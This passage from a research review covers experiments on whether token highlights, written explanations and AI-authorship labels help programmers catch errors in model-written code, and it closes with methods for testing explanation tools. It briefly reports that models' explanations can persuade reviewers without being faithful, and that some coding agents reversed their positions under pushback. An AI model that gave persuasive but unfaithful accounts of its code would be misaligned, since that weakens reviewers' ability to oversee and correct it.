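| Characters added to the code | 146.9 | 120.5 | 90.7 |
| Usefulness of the highlights, out of 7 | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |
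| Participants who ranked this version first | 9 | 8 | 13 |

Highlights based on generation probability brought no measurable benefit over having none. One participant said there were so many that "it was noise, so I completely ignored it". Newer models may not make such highlights more informative. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports that the average token probability for several later open models was typically above 0.90 in both correct and incorrect programs. On HumanEval+, the two averages differed by only 0.007 to 0.012.

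Participants were significantly faster with highlights based on the edit model than with those based on generation probabilities (p = 0.003). A team deciding whether to add highlights would care more about the comparison with no highlights. The edit model saved 40 seconds on average in that comparison, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.066). Participants also added significantly fewer characters with the edit model than with no highlights, which is an improvement only if the resulting code is correct.

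The ten-minute limit probably hid part of the time saved, because the researchers recorded ten minutes for anyone who ran out of time. The limit also makes the test results hard to interpret. On Base 7 and Most Common Word, everyone who submitted early passed all the tests, so the scores depended largely on who finished. On Ugly Number, those who finished in time passed 100% of the tests with no highlights, 33% with generation probabilities and 50% with the edit model, though these groups were very small.

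The differences in tests passed were not significant (p = 0.145), so the gap between 38.3% and 50.0% could be due to chance. But with only 30 sessions in each condition, the experiment could also easily have missed a real improvement. Results varied more with Python experience than with highlighting. Participants with less than a year of experience passed 8.3% of the tests, and those with more than five years passed 51.5%.

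The edit model's usefulness rating of 3.92 is just below neutral. Some participants said the highlights showed them where to look but not whether to delete the token, change it or add something. The rankings are less informative, because participants seem to have judged each version mainly by the quality of Codex's code, which varied by task.

These results don't measure how often programmers detect faults. All three functions were faulty and failed the supplied tests, so participants already knew that something was wrong. A reviewer often has to decide whether the code has a fault at all, and loses time when correct code is highlighted.

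### Which tokens people changed

People were more likely to change a token if the edit model had highlighted it. To separate the effect of the highlight from the effect of the fault beneath it, Vasconcelos and colleagues looked at what happened to the same tokens when they had no highlight:

| Tokens chosen by | Kept when highlighted | Same tokens kept in the no-highlights condition | Other tokens kept in the highlighted condition |
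|---|---|---|---|
| Generation probability | 73.9% | 76.8% | 80.9% |
| Edit model | 35.3% | 53.5% | 87.1% |

The edit model's highlights lowered the share of these tokens that people kept by about 18 percentage points, while highlights based on generation probability lowered it by only 3. People therefore seem to have looked at the highlighted token and changed it if they saw a reason to, rather than merely because it was coloured.

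The edit model's highlights seem to have drawn edits to the marked code without reducing edits elsewhere. Participants kept 87.1% of the tokens that the model left unmarked. Without highlights, they kept 79.3% of all tokens, but that figure includes the faulty tokens they were most likely to change anyway. Excluding those tokens, the paper's averages imply a figure of about 87% for the no-highlights condition too.

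### A correct highlight and an unfinished repair

The base-7 task shows a risk that these averages don't capture. The following function is a reconstruction with the same kind of fault, not Codex's exact code:

```python
def base7(num):
    if num < 0:
        return "-" + base7(-num)
    if num == 0:
        return "0"
    return base7(num // 7) + str(num % 7)
```

The last line divides the number by 7, converts the whole-number part of the result in the same way, and adds the remainder as the final digit. For 100, the remainders are 2, 0 and 2, so the answer should be "202". But the function keeps dividing until it reaches 0, then puts a "0" at the front and returns "0202".

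In the experiment, the edit model highlighted a single character, the unwanted "0". In the reconstruction, deleting the character between the quotation marks gives "202" for 100 and "-10" for −7, both correct. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, editing only the highlighted character was enough to pass all the supplied tests, but the function still handled an edge case wrongly. In the reconstruction, the edge case is zero, for which the function now returns an empty string. A complete repair also has to change the condition on the line above:

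```diff
-    if num == 0:
-        return "0"
+    if num < 7:
+        return str(num)
```

The highlight was correct, since the "0" caused the failing tests. But once a programmer has deleted it and every test passes, they have no obvious reason to keep looking.

Eight of the 30 participants left the edge case wrong (2 of 11 with no highlights, 3 of 10 with generation probabilities and 3 of 9 with the edit model), so the mistake was about as common in each condition. Those who made it took an average of 7.53 minutes with no highlights, 9.05 with generation probabilities and 6.84 with the edit model. The shorter time with the edit model could mean that people relied on the highlights and stopped early, but each average covers only two or three people, which is very weak evidence.

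A separate experiment on code review provides better evidence that pointing to faults narrows where reviewers look. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers carried out 72 reviews of small programs with planted problems. Some reviews started with comments from GPT-4, and others with a list of every planted problem, which the researchers presented as automatically generated. In both cases, the developers mostly commented on the places already mentioned, while those who started without comments chose much more varied places. GPT-4's comments increased the number of minor problems they found, but not the number of serious ones. Even the complete list saved no time, because the developers still had to check each comment against the code.

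An edit model can also miss the same mistakes as the programmers whose edits it uses. The six programmers who corrected the base-7 function had tests too, and if those tests left out the edge case, most of the six may have stopped at the same point. Data from more users would not necessarily solve this, because if programmers rarely notice a certain kind of mistake, they will rarely edit it, and the model will leave it unmarked. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), 86 Python programmers judged assertions, which are statements in code that a condition must hold. They were right about 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were similarly confident about both.

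Highlighting cannot mark code that is missing. In the digit-shifting function, a tool can colour the wrong operator but not a forgotten special case, because there is no token for it. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest marking the margin where something may be missing. Several of their participants took the absence of a highlight as a sign that the code was right, so a tool should make clear that unmarked code may still be wrong.

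### What programmers want highlights to show

After the tasks, participants discussed pictures of alternative designs. Almost all of them disliked exact percentages, which they found distracting and hard to interpret. Many preferred several levels of shading, so that they could start with the most doubtful code. A single score for the whole function was also unpopular, because participants would still have to find the error themselves.

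Many participants wanted a reason for the doubt, such as the type of possible problem. Some asked for a slider or a few settings to control how uncertain a token had to be before the tool highlighted it. Code that handles payments might need a lower threshold than a throwaway script. Some suggested marking whole lines or blocks instead of scattered tokens. If the model was very uncertain about a suggestion, participants preferred no suggestion to one covered in highlights.

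Participants saw little use in a list of alternative tokens, because typing a small correction was quicker, but they thought alternatives for a whole line or block could help. They also disliked highlights that changed as they typed, and some suggested a button to update them.

Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, asked what reviewers need when a coding agent changes several files. In workshops with 17 practitioners, participants proposed risk ratings for each file and line, some based on how rarely the project had changed that code. They also proposed traffic-light colours from a second AI model acting as a judge, with explanations of what to check.

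The researchers then showed 43 people an animated demonstration. Of these, 63% expected the tool to reduce their review effort and 67% thought it would help them assess whether code was trustworthy. None of them used the prototype to review a change. A red light from an AI judge is also that model's estimate, so it needs the same testing as any other confidence score.

### Later studies

As of December 2026, no experiment appears to have measured how highlights or confidence labels affect the detection rate for code by current models or for agent-written changes, although *HiLDe* comes closest.

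*HiLDe* (Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2025) tested a coding assistant based on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B that highlights important choices in the code. It selects them using the model's uncertainty about each token and a second model that rates how much the alternatives would change the program. The second model's ratings should remove highlights from variable names and add them to common but insecure functions that the code model chooses with confidence. Clicking a highlight shows alternative versions of the line, each with a short explanation. For a line that stores a password, for example, the user can compare several methods of scrambling it and see which are more secure.

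Eighteen programmers, 16 of them students, completed two short tasks with HiLDe and two with an ordinary assistant that used the same model and offered up to five complete alternatives. The instructions did not mention security.

| | HiLDe | Ordinary assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of vulnerabilities | 2.67 | 3.89 |
| Share of the 42 deliberate security repairs | 71% | 29% |
| Average time before accepting a suggestion | 76 seconds | 36 seconds |
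| Confidence in the solution, out of 5 | 4.4 | 4.5 |

The 31% reduction in vulnerabilities was significant (p = 0.01) and is the best evidence so far that an interface with highlights can lead to better code. But we can't tell whether the highlights were responsible. The ordinary assistant only ever suggested one insecure way of scrambling passwords, while HiLDe also showed better ones, so the alternatives and explanations may have caused most of the reduction. The number of faults in the suggestions also varied from session to session, so the results can't be used to calculate a detection rate.

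The extra time also does not prove that participants checked more carefully. In an eye-tracking study, *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), reviewers looked longer at code labelled as AI-generated, but their eye movements showed no sign of a more thorough review. People had written all the code, including the code with that label.

Participants using HiLDe still missed a fault that its alternatives did not help them find. One task was to ensure that a file was inside a permitted folder. Many participants chose an option that blocked the simplest way to bypass the check, but none chose the function that would also have stopped a link inside the folder from leading to a file outside it. As in the base-7 task, fixing one fault did not lead participants to find the next.

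### Highlights on changes at Meta

Meta has tried highlights on real changes at a much larger scale, though without a controlled comparison of the faults that reviewers find. In *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes*, Liu, Jabre and colleagues (2026) scored blocks of changed lines using the attention weights of a model that predicts whether a change will cause an outage, then highlighted the two highest-scoring blocks. In past changes that had caused outages, these blocks contained a line responsible for the outage 53.85% of the time and covered 26.28% of the changed lines on average.

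When the researchers added the highlights to Meta's review tool, 48 of the 55 pieces of feedback were negative. Users complained about marks on test files, automatically generated code and routine patterns. The highlights could also mislead, because a model may give a large attention weight to code that makes a change look safer. People with complaints may have been more likely to respond, so the feedback is better evidence of what went wrong than of how often it did. The researchers had not yet measured whether the highlights helped anyone prevent an outage.

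Another Meta tool, Spotlight, uses a language model to mark the parts of a change that most need checking and gives a reason for each. Maddila, Rashik and colleagues (2026), in *From Code Review to Code Critique*, tested it on 208 AI-assisted changes in which human reviewers had found a real problem. One of Spotlight's top five marks fell on a known problem in 9.8% of these changes, compared with 3.0% for Meta's existing AI reviewer. Spotlight's score for recognising that a change needed a comment implies that it marked nothing in about 42% of the changes.

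These misses matter because Meta also uses the absence of marks as evidence that a change is safe. During a trial in spring 2026, programmers could merge some of their own changes without a colleague's prior review if Spotlight marked nothing and another score indicated that the code matched the request. The researchers report no defects attributed to these self-reviewed changes, but developers later reversed 0.33% of them, compared with 0.17% of ordinary changes. Teams chose whether to join the trial and only some changes were eligible, so the difference may have other causes.

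The trial also showed some authors a score, from 0 to 100, for how far the code departed from the request. Between two versions of a change, authors who saw the score reduced it by 5.76 points more than those who did not (p = 0.026, one-sided). The authors had chosen which interface to use, and the researchers measured improvement with the same score they displayed. The result suggests that people respond to a visible score, but it doesn't show whether they found more faults.

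## Whether written explanations help reviewers catch errors or only raise trust

Many of the programmers who tried highlights wanted to know why the code was marked as doubtful. A written reason could help a reviewer check the code, but it could also persuade the reviewer to follow the tool without checking. To tell these effects apart, researchers have to include some wrong advice and count how often people follow it. The most detailed experiment on explanations in code review did not include wrong advice.

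### Three levels of explanation

For *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues asked 34 people to accept or reject nine real pull requests with advice from GPT-4o. The pull requests came from TheAlgorithms/Python, a collection of textbook algorithms such as bubble sort, and each changed fewer than 55 lines. Every participant reviewed three pull requests in each of three conditions:

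- In condition C, they saw only a recommendation to accept or reject the change.
- In condition B, they also saw five to ten review comments giving reasons, with an average total of 320 words.
- In condition A, they saw everything from condition B, plus highlights on the relevant code. Hovering over a highlight opened a longer explanation. These explanations averaged another 473 words per pull request.

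GPT-4o generated the highlights and explanations itself, and they are not based on measurements of its internal states. The researchers had the model write its comments before its recommendation to make the two more consistent, but they acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee that the comments faithfully reflect how the model reached its recommendation.

After each condition, participants rated seven statements about their trust in the system from 1 to 5.

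| | C: recommendation only | B: with reasons | A: with reasons and explanations tied to the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust, out of 5 | 3.41 | 3.77 | 3.99 |
| Decisions that agreed with the advice | 68 of 102 (66.67%) | 91 of 102 (89.22%) | 79 of 102 (77.45%) |
| Average time per pull request | 164 seconds | 148 seconds | 166 seconds |

After correction for multiple comparisons, trust differed significantly only between A and C, and agreement only between B and C. The drop in agreement from B to A could be due to chance (corrected p = 0.063), and the times did not differ significantly (p = 0.57). The experiment therefore doesn't show that adding the longer explanations to the review comments changed anything.

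One of the seven statements describes the system as very reliable and continues, "I can count on it to be correct all the time." GPT-4o is not always correct, so nobody should fully agree with this statement, but it was one of the four whose ratings differed significantly between conditions.

It is also unclear how much of the text people read. The text in condition A came to nearly 800 words per pull request, which would take more than three minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Half of the reviews in that condition took 130 seconds or less, including the time spent on the code. Some participants may have trusted the system more because it provided detailed explanations, regardless of their content.

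Information about how a tool works may also raise trust. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (Shah, Porter and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 71 computer science students before and after a lecture on GitHub Copilot and again after a ten-day project. Average trust rose. Students attributed this partly to Copilot's correct suggestions and partly to learning some basics of language processing and how Copilot uses context, knowledge that doesn't make its next suggestion more likely to be right.

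### Participants and task assignment

Gao and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Sixteen described themselves as some kind of developer, eight were students, nine chose "Other", and one is unaccounted for. Their ratings of their own Python skills ranged from 1 to 5 and averaged 3.18. One person completed the study in just over four minutes, and the researchers excluded nobody. Experienced reviewers working on their own project might respond differently, since they know the code and are affected by the result.

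A programming error also made some pull requests appear more often with one level of explanation than with another. The software was meant to pair sets of pull requests with levels of explanation at random, but it sorted the sets using a comparison that gave a random result each time, which makes some orders more likely than others.

If B happened to include more of the pull requests where GPT-4o's advice was obviously right, agreement would have been higher there regardless of what was in the comments. Gao and colleagues say they cannot rule this out. Their tests compare each participant's averages across the three conditions, without adjusting for the individual pull requests. They published the data, so other researchers could make that adjustment.

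### Why agreement can't settle the question

GPT-4o's recommendation matched the project's actual decision for all nine pull requests, so participants agreed with the project exactly as often as they agreed with the advice. By that standard, they made the right decision 89% of the time with review comments and 67% of the time with only a recommendation. But they never received bad advice, so the results don't show whether the explanations informed them or merely persuaded them.

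Suppose a team receives advice on 100 changes, and the advice is right for 80 of them. Without explanations, reviewers follow 65% of both the right and the wrong advice. Persuasive explanations raise both rates to 90%. Informative explanations raise the rate to 90% for right advice and lower it to 40% for wrong advice.

| | Right advice followed, out of 80 | Wrong advice followed, out of 20 | Overall agreement | Right decisions, out of 100 |
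|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 52 | 13 | 65% | 59 |
| Persuasive explanation | 72 | 18 | 90% | 74 |
| Informative explanation | 72 | 8 | 80% | 84 |

If an experiment included only correct advice, both explanations would produce 90% agreement. When some of the advice is wrong, the persuasive explanation produces more agreement than the other explanation but also more mistakes. It still leads to more correct decisions than no explanation, because most of the advice is correct. A team's overall results could therefore improve while its reviewers became worse at catching the tool's errors.

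Gao and colleagues suggest that people agreed with the AI less in condition A than in B because the detailed explanations encouraged scrutiny. All the written responses that expressed doubt about the AI's reasoning did come from A. One of these participants accepted a change that GPT-4o had recommended rejecting, because GPT-4o's argument seemed to contradict its conclusion. But the project had also rejected the change. If the project's decisions are the standard, this participant's closer reading led to a mistake, and every other disagreement with GPT-4o in the experiment was also a mistake.

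That standard is doubtful. A maintainer may reject working code because it duplicates something in the project or its author has stopped replying, and may merge code with a fault that nobody noticed. Participants saw the diff without this background. About 55% of the reasons they gave for their decisions concerned maintainability, on which competent reviewers can disagree. Planted faults or hidden tests would more reliably show whether a decision was right.

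The advice was also better than a team could expect, because the researchers adjusted their prompts on changes from the same repository until the output passed their checks on at least nine of them. They propose a follow-up experiment that combines each level of explanation with both correct and flawed advice. Including reviewers who receive no advice would also help, since even participants in condition C saw GPT-4o's recommendation.

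In an experiment by Tufano and colleagues, developers mostly agreed with GPT-4's comments, keeping an average of 89% of the problems it listed, but the comments did not help them find more of the serious problems. The comments did not make them more confident either, so explanatory text doesn't always raise confidence.

### Judging right and wrong assertions

In an experiment reported in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues showed 86 programmers ten functions each, with an assertion about each function's result. Some assertions were right and others were wrong. The programmers had to assume that each function was correct and decide whether its assertion was.

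For example, one function returns the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. For [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it should return [1]. A plausible but faulty assertion checks for [1, 1], with the repeat included, so it raises an error when the function is correct.

Some assertions had no comment. Others had a comment that described the assertion exactly, made it sound stricter than it was, made it sound looser, or made it sound stricter in some ways and looser in others. For example, a comment that left out the requirement that elements be unique made the assertion sound looser.

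Comments did not improve accuracy overall, and people were less accurate with poor comments than with exact ones (p = 0.037). The odds ratio was 0.58, so if people judged, for example, 65% of assertions correctly with exact comments, they would judge about 52% correctly with poor ones. Poor comments also raised average confidence from 3.99 out of 5 with no comment to 4.25 (p = 0.005).

This is the best evidence from programming that a written explanation can make people more confident without making them more accurate. Kaufman and colleagues report that accuracy fell relative to exact comments and confidence rose relative to no comment, so their results don't show that a poor comment is worse than none. They also chose comments with particular faults, which current models may produce less often.

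Ten developers thought aloud while working through similar tasks. They often compared each part of the assertion with the function's documentation. Reviewers who do this can miss an error when the wording matches but the logic fails on an unusual input. A reviewer of the digit-shifting function could make the same mistake by matching the description's wording to the task's special rule without trying 12 shifted by 2.

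Comments inside generated code may also affect how much of it people use. Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, gave 173 programmers AI-generated JavaScript solutions to a programming problem, with or without AI-generated comments. Comments significantly affected how similar the programmers' own answers were to the AI's solution, regardless of the programmers' expertise. Similarity measures how much of the code people adopted, but not whether they noticed its faults.

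### A case in which explanations helped

Explanations do not always increase overreliance. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* tested several kinds of support on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The table shows how often people agreed with the AI when it was right and recovered when it was wrong:

| Support | Agreement with right AI answers | Recovery from wrong AI answers | Overall accuracy |
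|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Predicted probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanations by experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanations by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The figures in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) imply that the AI was right on 60% of the questions, and that people who saw only its answers would have done better by always following them. People who also saw the language model's explanations did better than the AI alone and rejected more of its wrong answers. They still answered wrongly on more than half of the questions the AI got wrong.

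One possible reason is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of an argument against the text. The assertion tasks were also self-contained, but their comments only described what an assertion required and didn't argue whether it was right. If so, a statement such as "12 shifted by 2 gives '21', but the task requires '12'" should help a code reviewer more than a summary of the function. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this explanation.

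### Labels that say AI wrote the code

A team could also label code as AI-generated, hoping that reviewers will check it more carefully. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 385 participants, who each reviewed a change and decided whether to accept a proposed revision to it. The researchers varied whether the revision was correct, whether the code was simple or complex, and whether the label named a human or an AI as the source.

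Participants accepted wrong revisions significantly more often when the code was complex. There was no statistical evidence that the label affected their decisions or changed the effect of complexity. This result is especially relevant to review because the study separately measured correct decisions, acceptance of wrong revisions and rejection of correct ones. A label alone may therefore do little for reviewers when code is complex and they most need help.

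A smaller experiment found that people checked and repaired code better when they were told where it came from. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, asked 28 people, mostly students, to check and repair Java code that Copilot had written. In a program about a zoo, for example, Copilot's code for creating a lion set the colour of its feathers instead of its fur. The half of the participants who were told the code's origin also searched more and reported a higher mental workload.

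This evidence is limited because each group had 14 people. The informed participants also used Copilot more often during the task, and its help may account for some of the improvement. Participants in both groups had up to 20 minutes per task to find and repair errors, while those in Singh and colleagues' larger experiment had to accept or reject a revision. A warning may be more useful to people who have the time and instructions to act on it.

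### More time without a measured gain

Khojah and colleagues used eye tracking to study how labelling code as AI-generated affects the way people review it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, 32 practitioners from 20 organisations reviewed four Python files, averaging 77 lines. The researchers labelled seven segments of this human-written code as the work of CodeForgeAI, a fictional tool, for some participants and left the same segments unlabelled for others.

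The label made little difference to how long people spent on simple segments. On one complex 25-line segment, they looked at the code for about 15 seconds (60%) longer when it had the label. They did not read the labelled code more thoroughly, judging by the length of the jumps their eyes made between resting points (short jumps suggest close reading), although many said they had reviewed it more thoroughly.

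Suspicion may not explain all of the extra time. Each label also contained the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used it in their review. Some looked back and forth between the two to check that the code did what the prompt asked, which is a sensible way to find errors. The files contained planted faults, but Khojah and colleagues decided in advance not to measure how many of these faults participants found, so we don't know whether the extra time was useful.

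What reviewers are told about an author can also affect how they rate the code. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers reviewed the same four pieces of code with varying information about the author. A note that the author had used AI had no detectable effect on their ratings of the code or the author. But they rated identical code higher when the author was described as a principal engineer than when the author was described as an engineer at the most junior level.

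Some participants may have missed the note about AI, which was part of the commit message. They mentioned AI in their written feedback in 28 of 238 reviews with the note and 7 of 236 without it. Nearly all participants (97.8%) generated code with AI themselves. Butler and colleagues describe an earlier study at a Chinese technology company in which engineers rated colleagues who used AI as less competent. The lower ratings came almost entirely from reviewers who had not adopted AI. Opinions of AI-assisted work may therefore depend on whether reviewers use AI themselves.

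Three of the four pieces of code in the Microsoft experiment contained planted bugs. The researchers analysed ratings and counted comments, but did not analyse the bugs people found. The number of comments did not differ significantly with either label. A difference would not have shown whether people found more bugs, because a comment about a variable name counted as much as one about a bug.

### Explanations for people who don't read the code

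People who can't program have to rely on explanations. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) gave marketing and sales professionals written explanations of data analyses by Llama 3.1, an open model, without showing them the code. The researchers checked the explanations and edited them where necessary to describe the code faithfully in accessible language.

The researchers also tried to discourage overreliance. Every task carried a warning that the AI often makes mistakes, the instructions asked participants to identify shortcomings, and the three best performers received a bonus. Even so, the ten participants in the first survey did not consistently find any of the flaws, and each missed some that could lead to bad business decisions.

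Many of these flaws could be noticed without any knowledge of programming. When asked to explain sudden peaks in sales, the AI ignored holidays, and most participants did not object. They were better at noticing wrong steps than missing ones. Nobody pointed out variables that the AI should have added to its sales data. Code reviewers face the same difficulty when a description leaves out a requirement.

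In a second survey, with 18 participants, Virk and Liu divided the explanations into clear steps. Half of these also came with two alternative approaches for each step. One task was to find the effect of setting the best price between $800 and $1,200, but the AI had tested only $1,000. These are the shares of participants who noticed:

| Form of explanation | Noticed the flaw |
|---|---|
| Ordinary paragraphs | 5 of 10 |
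| Clear steps | 8 of 9 |
| Clear steps with alternatives | 4 of 9 |

Clear steps made a substantial difference only for this flaw. On four of the eight tasks, participants found more flaws when they also saw alternatives, although those flaws were not directly related to the alternatives. On three others, they did better with the steps alone. Some participants thought the alternatives were too technical, and several wanted graphs or concrete results instead of descriptions of statistical methods.

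These samples are too small to establish which format works best. The surveys also had no group without explanations, so they show how many flaws people missed with an explanation, but not whether it helped. The results do show that an accurate, readable explanation and a warning are not enough to make someone a reliable reviewer.

### Which studies counted errors

Among these studies of code, only Kaufman's and Tufano's compared how well people found errors with and without a model's written comments. Neither tested a coding agent's explanation of its own change.

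| Study | What the researchers varied | What they measured | Errors caught? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Level of explanation | Trust, agreement and time | No |
| Kaufman and colleagues | Presence and quality of comments | Judgements of right and wrong assertions, and confidence | Yes |
| Tufano and colleagues | AI review comments | Problems found, time and confidence | Yes |
| Li, Treude and Turel | Comments in generated code | Adoption of the code | No |
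| *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* | Type of support | Responses to right and wrong AI answers | Yes, but not in code |
| Singh and colleagues | Authorship label and complexity | Acceptance of right and wrong revisions | Yes |
| Tang and colleagues | Whether people knew AI wrote the code | Checking and repair, search effort and workload | Yes |
| Khojah and colleagues | AI label with prompt | Eye movements and review strategies | No |
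| Butler and colleagues | AI use and author's rank | Ratings and number of comments | No |
| Virk and Liu | Format of explanations | Flaws found in data analyses | Yes |
| Shah and colleagues | Nothing; surveys over time | Trust | No |

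## Choosing an explanation tool and testing it in a review team

A team considering an explanation tool needs to know whether its own reviewers catch more faults with it, and published studies seldom show this. The team can find out in six steps: name the decision it wants to improve, list what it can access, choose a method, check the method without human participants, test it with reviewers, and monitor it in use. The early steps take little effort and can rule out a poor tool before the team runs a trial.

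### Start with the decision

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises teams that label AI-written code to identify which review decision the label should influence, and to measure what reviewers do and repair rather than how many changes carry a label. The same advice applies to any explanation tool. For example, a team can test whether a tool improves or worsens reviewers' choice of which of 14 changed files to read first, but a goal like "understand the agent's code better" is too vague to test.

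The team should write down what a reviewer would do differently after seeing the tool's output. It should set a target before seeing any results, for example a detection rate at least 10 percentage points higher, with wrongful rejections up by no more than 3 points.

Next, the team lists what it can use, including the text of the suggestion, the exact prompt and context, the agent's log, repeated queries, token probabilities, weights and training data. It also needs a place to run the code and a record of past faults. Missing items rule out some methods. For instance, if a coding assistant doesn't save the context it sent to the model, nobody can later work out which file influenced the suggestion.

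The table matches common review questions to methods:

| Reviewer's question | Method | Access needed | Main way it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did this requirement or file affect the code? | Change it and rerun the model; input attribution if there are many candidates | Full prompt and repeated queries | The model may use a requirement and still implement it wrongly |
| Does similar code exist, and under what licence? | Code referencing | The suggestion and an index | A match may not be the source, and finding none doesn't prove originality |
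| Which training examples influenced the code? | Training-data influence | Weights and training data | High-ranking examples may be only loosely related |
| Which changes need the most careful review? | Confidence score for each change | Text or token probabilities, and past results | Scores may look calibrated without separating good changes from bad |
| Which lines are most likely to be wrong? | Repeated answers, line ratings or a probe | Repeated queries, or an open model and labelled code | Most flags may be false alarms, and missing code has no line to flag |
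| Is the description of the change true? | Check each claim against the diff, tests and log | Text, log and runnable code | The description may omit a requirement |
| Why did the model choose this approach? | Written reasons, tested by changing the supposed cause | Text and repeated queries | A convincing reason may have had no effect |
| Does the code work for this input? | Run it | Runnable code | A pass covers only the inputs tested |

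The last row involves no explanation, and it is often the right choice.

### A layered workflow for large changes

A change to many files involves a series of decisions, and each may need a different tool. Workshops held by Heander and colleagues produced a workflow for such changes. The 17 practitioners first sorted the problems of reviewing these changes into four groups: trust, lack of control, quality and user interface. They then voted on which groups were dangerous, and trust received 12 votes and lack of control the other 5.

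Participants had trouble trusting the agents because the agents did not state their assumptions, did not show alternatives, and presented every file with the same confidence. Agents sometimes used the wrong version of a library even when the prompt specified the right one. An agent could also defend its solution firmly, then reverse itself as soon as the user objected. Some participants worried that agents had permission to run too many commands.

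The most common topics in the notes were broken code (13 notes) and code that didn't match the user's intent (8). The researchers set these aside as problems to solve while generating the code, and concentrated on trust. That limits what a team can expect from the workflow, because finding broken or unwanted code is a large part of a reviewer's job.

Seven of the 17 practitioners returned to design the workflow, which has three levels:

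- The overview shows diagrams of the architecture and data flow, a walk-through of the model's reasoning, and the number of tokens the model spent on each part. An unusually low or high number might point to a neglected or overcomplicated part.
- The file level adds risk ratings and an AI judge's verdicts. It also shows the limits on the agent's actions and provides a protected place to run checks.
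- The snippet level divides the change into chunks. A chunk is the smallest set of edits that a team can apply together without breaking compilation or the tests. Each chunk has links to the relevant parts of the prompt and the model's reasoning.

The parts of this workflow rest on very different evidence. A team can check a chunk by applying it and running the tests. A risk rating based on how rarely the project has changed a file reflects the project's history and is weak evidence of whether the new code is right. The walk-through and the links to the reasoning depend on the model's own account, which may not be faithful.

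In the follow-up survey of 43 people, the average ratings out of 5 were 3.50 for the overview, 3.69 for the file level and 3.91 for the snippet level. Most respondents (72%) said they would use such a tool, and 52% expected it to reduce the effort of judging whether code was trustworthy. Five respondents suggested dropping the fixed levels so that reviewers could move freely between views.

These ratings measure expectations after a demonstration, and the survey contains no data on faults caught, sound changes rejected or time spent. About a third of the respondents had also taken part in one of the workshops, which may have made them more favourable. The researchers discarded 54 of the 97 responses because they appeared to come from language models, and teams that recruit reviewers online may face the same problem.

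### Deletion tests

The team can next check whether the tool's output is accurate, without involving any reviewers. For input attribution, the basic check is to delete the parts of the prompt with the highest scores and see how much the output changes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the standard measures:

comprehensiveness = L(whole prompt) − L(prompt without the top parts)

sufficiency = L(whole prompt) − L(top parts alone)

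Here L can be the average log probability of the suggestion's tokens. If the scores are faithful, the code should become much less likely without the top parts, so comprehensiveness should be high. The code should also remain likely with only those parts, so sufficiency should be low.

Suppose L is −0.2 for the whole prompt, −1.1 without the two top blocks, and −0.3 with those two blocks alone. Comprehensiveness is then 0.9 and sufficiency 0.1. These figures mean little without a comparison, so the team should also delete randomly chosen blocks of the same total length. If that lowers L only to −0.5, a drop of 0.3, the tool has found blocks that matter more than most.

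The test has to delete the same amount of the input for every tool. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) shows that some existing tests keep more of the input for methods that give higher scores on average. Such a method can look more faithful merely because the model still has more of the prompt.

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, adds that the tester should change only the parts that received scores and should measure the probability of the original output instead of generating a new one. Closed models rarely provide the probability of a text that the user supplies. A team that uses one can instead generate the code several times with and without each part, but this shows how the part affects new suggestions, not the original one.

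The tester also has to know whether the tool could assign scores to the model's own earlier tokens. In an experiment with 120 general-knowledge questions, Nguyen scored all the input the model had when it produced each token of its answer. The tokens it had already written received 29% of the total, and the question received 25%. In code, when the model writes a line that calls `len(s)`, most of the score may go to the earlier line where it defined `s`. A reviewer could then wrongly conclude that the request hardly mattered.

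If a tool fails the deletion test, the test itself may be at fault. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) deals with this by using sentences that contain exactly one word expressing a positive or negative opinion and deleting that word, so the expected effect is known in advance. A team could similarly ask for a function that returns the text "QX7" for an empty list. The model is very unlikely to write "QX7" without that instruction, so a test that finds no effect from deleting the instruction is useless.

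### Irrelevant inputs and seeded faults

A team can also repeat the irrelevant-input test of Vitale and colleagues, who added an irrelevant sentence at a random position in the prompt and kept it close in length to the other parts. The team should first run the original prompt several times, since the code may vary without any added text. Unlike Vitale and colleagues, it should keep the cases in which the added sentence changes the code, and check them separately. The sentence's score should be clearly higher in those cases, because reviewers most need a warning when irrelevant text has affected the suggestion.

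Code referencing needs a different version of this check. The team can submit functions copied from known public files, with some variables renamed, and count how many the tool finds. It can also submit new code written by its own programmers and see how often the tool reports a match.

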